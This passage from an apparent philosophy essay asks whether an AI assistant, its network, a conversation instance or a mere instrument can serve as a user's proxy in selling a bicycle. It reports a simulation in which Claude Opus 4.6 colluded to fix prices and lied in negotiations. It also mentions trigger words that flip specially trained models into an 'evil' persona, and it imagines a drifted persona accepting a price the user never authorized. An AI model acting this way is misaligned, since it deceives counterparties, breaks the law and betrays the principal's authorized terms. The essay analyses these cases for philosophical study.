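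Jacopin repeated the experiment with two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, the third line ended in "about" and Gemma had to finish the fourth, "And found a hidden passage". Suppressing the features for rhymes with "about" and injecting "around" at the last position before the missing word raised the probability of "around" from roughly 5 in 100 million to 46 percent. The same kind of change at the line break had no effect. These models seem to select a rhyme only just before writing it.

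Jacopin also found that no later layer reversed the small models' choice, even when it was wrong, and calls this commitment. Bratman uses the word for people sticking to their intentions because they have no good reason to reconsider them, whereas the models' choice only lasts through the rest of one computation.

Other studies also find planning, mostly over short distances. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report signs of it in 23 openly available models. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* applies a stricter standard, requiring a representation to help cause both the planned word and earlier text that prepares for it. A feature for "accountant" that makes a model write "an" instead of "a" meets this standard. In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

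Williams's other example is closer to what Ana needs. Eric Todd and colleagues showed models pairs of opposites, such as "rich, poor" and "big, small", and found an internal representation of the task, which they call a *function vector*. When they inserted this vector into a model that was processing only the word "common", the model answered "rare". "Work for the seller" is a task of this kind, because it applies to whatever Ben says next. A function vector for that task would be a better candidate for part of a proxy's intention than a planned rhyme.

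Williams told the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that the overall result is mixed, and that there may be no clear yes-or-no answer to whether these states are intentions. Friedman and Duede (2026) are more sceptical of the method. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, they argue that matching internal features to beliefs, desires or intentions is too fragile unless researchers ground it in behaviour. Ward and colleagues (2024) define the intention with which an agent acts by its reasons for its decision, and they use this definition to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. This definition suits the question about proxies because a proxy differs from other sellers mainly in its reason for selling.

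### What a plan for Ana would add

Suppose researchers found a feature for "refuse anything below 200" that was active before the Assistant answered Ben and caused the refusal. Like the feature for "rabbit", it would be a target that guides the words leading up to it. To count as a proxy intention, it would also have to depend on Ana's authorization.

Researchers could test this by having different people try to change the target. If Ana writes that she now wants 230, the target should move to 230, and if she decides to keep the bicycle, the target should disappear. If Ben writes that the seller will now take 150, the target should not change. If anyone's message could move the target, it would be a number picked up from the text, and if nobody could move it, it would be more like a habit. If only Ana could move it, that would be good evidence that the system treats her as the source of its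 instructions.

Pursuing a principal's goal is not enough either, because a proxy intends to do what the principal has authorized, which may be less than the principal would like. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. This served the owner's goal, but price-fixing is generally illegal, and Garcia-Godinez holds that nobody can authorize a proxy to commit a crime. On that account, Claude was not acting as the owner's proxy when it fixed prices, and would not have been even if the owner had ordered it to.

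### The Assistant as proxy

Ana addresses her request to "you", presumably meaning whoever answers. A platform's system prompt may give that "you" a name and a job. Claude's constitution describes a character called Claude and lists the parties it should act for. Texts like these assign principals to a character and don't give instructions to a set of weights.

Such texts can also help create the character. Marks and colleagues write that Claude's constitution "plays a role in constituting Claude", because it describes a new kind of AI character that training then draws out. They cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. A description of whom the Assistant serves could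 presumably shape its conduct in a similar way.

Someone can behave as though they had accepted a role without accepting it. Training, unlike captivity, is supposed to produce someone who agrees to the role, so the Assistant's agreement differs from that of Ludwig's prisoner of war, even though developers chose the Assistant's values. The Assistant's ability to decline seems more important. Because Assistants refuse some requests, the answer "I'll sell it for you" gives the user some information, which it would not if the Assistant agreed to everything.

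A more basic objection is that if the Assistant is a character, perhaps it can't represent a real seller. Atticus Finch, the lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, accepts a client, understands the case and argues it sincerely in court, but he has never represented a real defendant. Marks and colleagues call it sensible to attribute goals and beliefs to the Assistant, but they say the same about Linda and David, the ex-colleagues in their story. This doesn't answer the objection, because we can discuss what a character like David wants without being able to hire him.

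The better reply is that the Assistant's words depend on Ana's instructions and Ben's offers as they arrive. The words may also have real effects, such as leading Ben to pay, but that is not sufficient. Ben might also pay 220 euros for a bicycle because a character in a novel praised the model, and the character would not have sold it to him. An actor who plays a lawyer at a real negotiation, with a real client's authorization, and keeps to the client's terms does represent the client, even though the actor is performing. Human spokespersons also speak in a role, and may privately disagree with every word.

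In both of these human cases, the person who has taken on the role has the intentions. The comparison supports treating the Assistant as the proxy only if the processes that produce its replies include something that works like an intention of its own. Gemma's preferences changed with its persona, which gives this some support. The objection therefore leaves open the possibility that a character could be a proxy, but it shows that we can't settle the matter by pointing out how naturally we talk about what the Assistant wants.

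Another difficulty is that the Assistant may not be continuously present. If the persona is active only while the network generates replies, "the persona speaks but the model listens", as Beckmann and Butlin put it, and nobody who had accepted Ana's task would be there when she wrote to cancel it. Beckmann and Butlin think it more promising to count the persona as present during her turn, because the model is poised to return to it. This is quite reasonable for a proxy, since Ana's brother remains her proxy while he is asleep.

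### The network as proxy

The case for the network is that it does all the tracking, and its main weakness is acceptance. When Ana's brother agrees to sell the bicycle, agreeing changes him, because he remembers what he promised and acts on it later. Ana's conversation doesn't change the network's weights. Any trace of her authorization is in the text and activations of that one conversation, and the same weights also produce the greedy dealer and, if the software prompts for them, Ben's lines.

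A defender could say that during training the network accepted a general role of working for whoever the instructions name as the principal. People can accept a role this way, as new members of an organization do in Ludwig's account, but they are already agents when they join. Developers train the network by adjusting its weights, and there may be nobody in the network to agree to anything.

That would be different if the network had goals of its own. It could then take on Ana's sale as a means to one of those goals and still be her proxy, provided that her authorization settled the terms. An estate agent who cares only about the commission can represent a seller in the same way. But the network would also be working for Ben if he used an assistant built on the same model, and for thousands of other people with conflicting interests. So even if evidence showed that the network was an agent,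 that would not make it a very suitable representative.

Beckmann and Butlin describe a case in which the distinction between network and persona would matter less. If training made every persona except the Assistant inaccessible, then on their model-persona view the model would sustain only one mind, and the network would no longer support many characters. But someone would still have to accept Ana's particular task, and that could happen only in her conversation.

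### The virtual instance as proxy

Ana's instruction, the promise to carry it out and the bargaining with Ben all belong to one conversation, so the virtual instance contains both the information about Ana and any commitment to her. Attention can carry a plan from one word to the next and could carry a bargaining strategy from one message to the next in the same way, though none of the studies discussed here has shown this for a whole negotiation. If anything in the system is an agent, the virtual instance fits the conditions on grasp, guidance and acceptance more easily than the other candidates do.

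Ordinary technical events can make it unclear whether the persistence condition is met. When a conversation moves to another server, Beckmann and Butlin allow that the same virtual instance may continue, with the system periodically reconstructing its states, or that a new instance may begin by repeating its predecessor's history. If it were a new instance, Ana's proxy could change whenever the platform rerouted its traffic, although neither she nor Ben could notice. For deciding who represents her, it makes more sense to count one instance throughout.

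A change of model is more serious, because the new model has to make its own plans. Ana's minimum would survive because it is in the transcript, but an unwritten plan to start at 240 and come down slowly might be lost. Like the friend Ana's brother sends, the new model would also have to accept the task for itself.

The hardest case is one in which the character changes but the model does not. Beckmann and Butlin cite studies in which conversations containing risky financial advice or historical facts about Hitler pushed a model into the "evil" persona without any further training. In specially trained models, a trigger word can cause such a shift suddenly. After such a shift, the virtual instance would still exist and have full access to its earlier promise to Ana, but it might have no inclination to keep that promise. A party can therefore lose its proxy intention during a conversation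 even though the party itself persists.

### Dividing the work between network and persona

The experiments on personas suggest a compromise. When the character changes, the facts about Ana probably stay in the network, but the wish to get her a good price probably disappears with the Assistant. Perhaps, then, the network keeps track of Ana, the Assistant holds the commitment, and the proxy intention belongs to the two together.

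An estate agency divides its work in a similar way. The owner's minimum price is in a database, and the agent has promised not to sell for less. We would say that the intention to sell belongs to the agent, who looks up the figure, and not to the agent and the database together. If the Assistant can use what the network tracks, it has the necessary grasp, and the whole intention can belong to it. Otherwise, it has promised to respect a minimum it doesn't know, and the network's accurate record does not help it keep the promise.

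Some cases fall in between, because a fact the Assistant can't report may still influence its offers. But an estate agent who doesn't notice her own reaction to a buyer's accent still intends to sell on the owner's terms, and that intention is entirely hers.

Group agents may seem a better comparison. A company can intend to sell a building even if one department knows the lowest acceptable price and another does the negotiating. Garcia-Godinez describes group agents as structured wholes whose members contribute by acting in their roles, and he accepts that a group such as a law firm can be a proxy. Ludwig thinks a group can act without being an additional agent beyond its members, because this requires only individuals who exercise their own agency in accepted roles.

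On both accounts, the members are agents. The network produces the Assistant, so the two are not separate members of a group, just as a lawyer and the brain that produces her arguments do not make up a law firm. The comparison would work better if the network had its own goals, because two agents could then cooperate, but each would still have to take on a part in Ana's sale.

Proxy action in general also doesn't provide a model for a divided intention. Ana and her brother both contribute to the sale, but each has a complete intention of their own, she when she authorizes it and he when he carries it out.

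The example of the company does make it plausible that a whole can have an intention that none of its parts has separately. The relevant whole would be the virtual instance, which includes the stored information about Ana and the persona currently using it. The divided view therefore seems to be an account of how a virtual instance might work, not a separate candidate.

### Only an instrument

Investors sometimes place a limit order, an instruction to sell shares automatically if the price reaches a certain level. The software that executes the order has not accepted a role and has no intentions. The investor uses it to sell the shares. On the instrument view, Ana's assistant is the same kind of tool, though it is more complex and also writes messages.

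This view can explain results that the principal did not specify, which are only weak evidence of a proxy. Ana's assistant may settle on 205 euros, a figure she never chose, but a limit order to sell at 200 can also be filled at 205. The investor has then sold at that price, although nobody chose it. The evidence becomes stronger as the system has more to decide, such as whether Ben is trustworthy or whether to wait for another buyer, because it then has to weigh reasons that Ana never considered.

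A debate about what the internal states of AI models represent also bears on the instrument view. On an influential approach, what a state represents depends on functions it acquired through the system's causal history, for example in training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes an alternative, on which the intentions of designers, deployers and users may play a part. If so, an internal state might represent Ana's minimum partly because people use the system to sell things, much as a needle's position represents the amount of petrol because someone built and installed a fuel gauge. This makes the assistant look more like an instrument, but it doesn't settle the question, because the meanings of people's words also depend on other people, and people still use those words to form and state their own intentions.

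If the assistant is an instrument, any proxy must be the person or company that uses it for Ana. When she runs it on her own phone, she is selling her bicycle herself. When her brother has it write his messages to Ben, he is her proxy. When a platform agrees to sell the bicycle for her, the company may be her proxy. A company can accept the task and take responsibility for mistakes, and it remains the same company even if the persona or model talking to Ben changes.

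Treating the company as the proxy is difficult because Garcia-Godinez holds that corporations can act only through proxies of their own. If no employee ever sees Ana's conversation, it is unclear who carries out the sale for the company. The company could reply that its staff set up the procedure in advance, as the owner of a vending machine does, and that no further decision was necessary. It would then have a general intention to sell users' goods on the users' terms. Ludwig's investor has a similarly general intention about his shares, but his proxy intends each particular purchase, whereas in Ana's case nobody intends the particular sale. That seems acceptable when the user's terms leave little to decide, but it is harder to accept when the assistant does all the bargaining.

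Ana can also get much of what she wants without any proxy. A guardian acts in a child's name without being a proxy, but the role still requires her to exercise her own agency. A status function, unlike a status role, can belong to an object. A royal seal, for example, makes a document official. In the same way, people could agree that messages from Ana's assistant count as her offers. Ben could then hold her to a price of 205 even if nothing in the system had any intentions.

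Responsibility does not require a proxy either. Garcia-Godinez separates the *authorship* of an action from the *ownership* of its consequences. When an employee is negligent, the conduct is the employee's, but the employer may have to pay for it. A platform could likewise owe Ana compensation for a bad sale. If Ana had only an instrument, however, nothing in the negotiation would refuse a deal because she had not authorized it. Software might block the deal, but only mechanically, as a lock does.

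### When the persona drifts during Ana's sale

Suppose Ana asks the Assistant to sell her bicycle for at least 200 euros, and it agrees. Ben, a potential buyer, joins the conversation, talks about his divorce, and then asks what it is like to be an AI. Lu and colleagues saw models drift in this sort of conversation. After 20 messages, the Assistant has given way to a character like Aura, which claims to be conscious and cares little about money. Ben offers 170 euros, and the character accepts. The model has not changed, and Ana's instruction is still in the transcript.

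The table assumes, for each view that allows a proxy, that the candidate really was an agent and had accepted the task.

| View | Ana's proxy before the drift | Ana's proxy after the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant in this conversation (instance-persona) | The Assistant | Gone; a new character has replaced the Assistant but has no authorization |
| Assistant wherever the model runs (model-persona) | The Assistant | Still exists, but a different character is speaking here |
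| Network | The network | Remains, in a different character |
| Virtual instance or thread | The party that lasts through the conversation | Remains, but has stopped following her instructions |
| Divided view | The network and the Assistant together | Incomplete; the information remains without the commitment |
| Instrument, or no lasting party | Never existed in the system | Never existed in the system |

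On the instance-persona view, the new character can use what the Assistant learned and even draw on its plans, but having access to the Assistant's promise doesn't mean it made that promise. Ana authorized the Assistant and said nothing about passing the task on, so the new character is like a stranger who has found her brother's notes. If she liked the result, she could perhaps adopt the sale afterwards, as Paterson's diner adopts the meal a friend has ordered, but she is unlikely to adopt a sale at 170.

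The model-persona view makes recovery easier, because Ana would have the same proxy again if the platform steered the conversation back to the Assistant. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of a user who loses his account, starts again with the same model and coaxes it back into being Aura. It is natural to say he has partly recovered the companion he knew. But Aura would not remember him, and an Assistant in a new conversation would not remember Ana. She would have to give it her instructions again, so it is doubtful that the old authorization survived in any useful sense.

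If the virtual instance is the proxy, the sale resembles one by a human agent who has changed their mind and who still holds the role but has exceeded the power that came with it. On Garcia-Godinez's account, the proxy, not Ana, is then the author of the sale. That protects her in principle, but a virtual instance has no money to compensate her, so in practice she would have to turn to the platform. The network view leads to the same conclusion about the sale, if the network was ever her proxy.

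On the instrument view, Ana's software has malfunctioned, or Ben has found a way to make it malfunction, but no one has betrayed her. Whether she, Ben or the platform should bear the loss would depend on what the platform had promised and on what Ben could reasonably believe about the offer.

The views differ more if the sale goes better for Ana. Suppose the new character talks about its inner life but turns down 170 and agrees on 205. If the virtual instance is the proxy, Ana has sold her bicycle through the same party she authorized, despite its odd manner. If the Assistant was the proxy, a different character has obtained a price Ana would have accepted, and its reason for doing so matters. Suppose Ana then writes, before Ben pays, that she has decided to keep the bicycle. If the new character calls off the sale because she asked, it is treating her as its principal and has arguably taken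 over the task, although she never chose it. If it insists on selling at 205, it had adopted her price without treating her as its principal.
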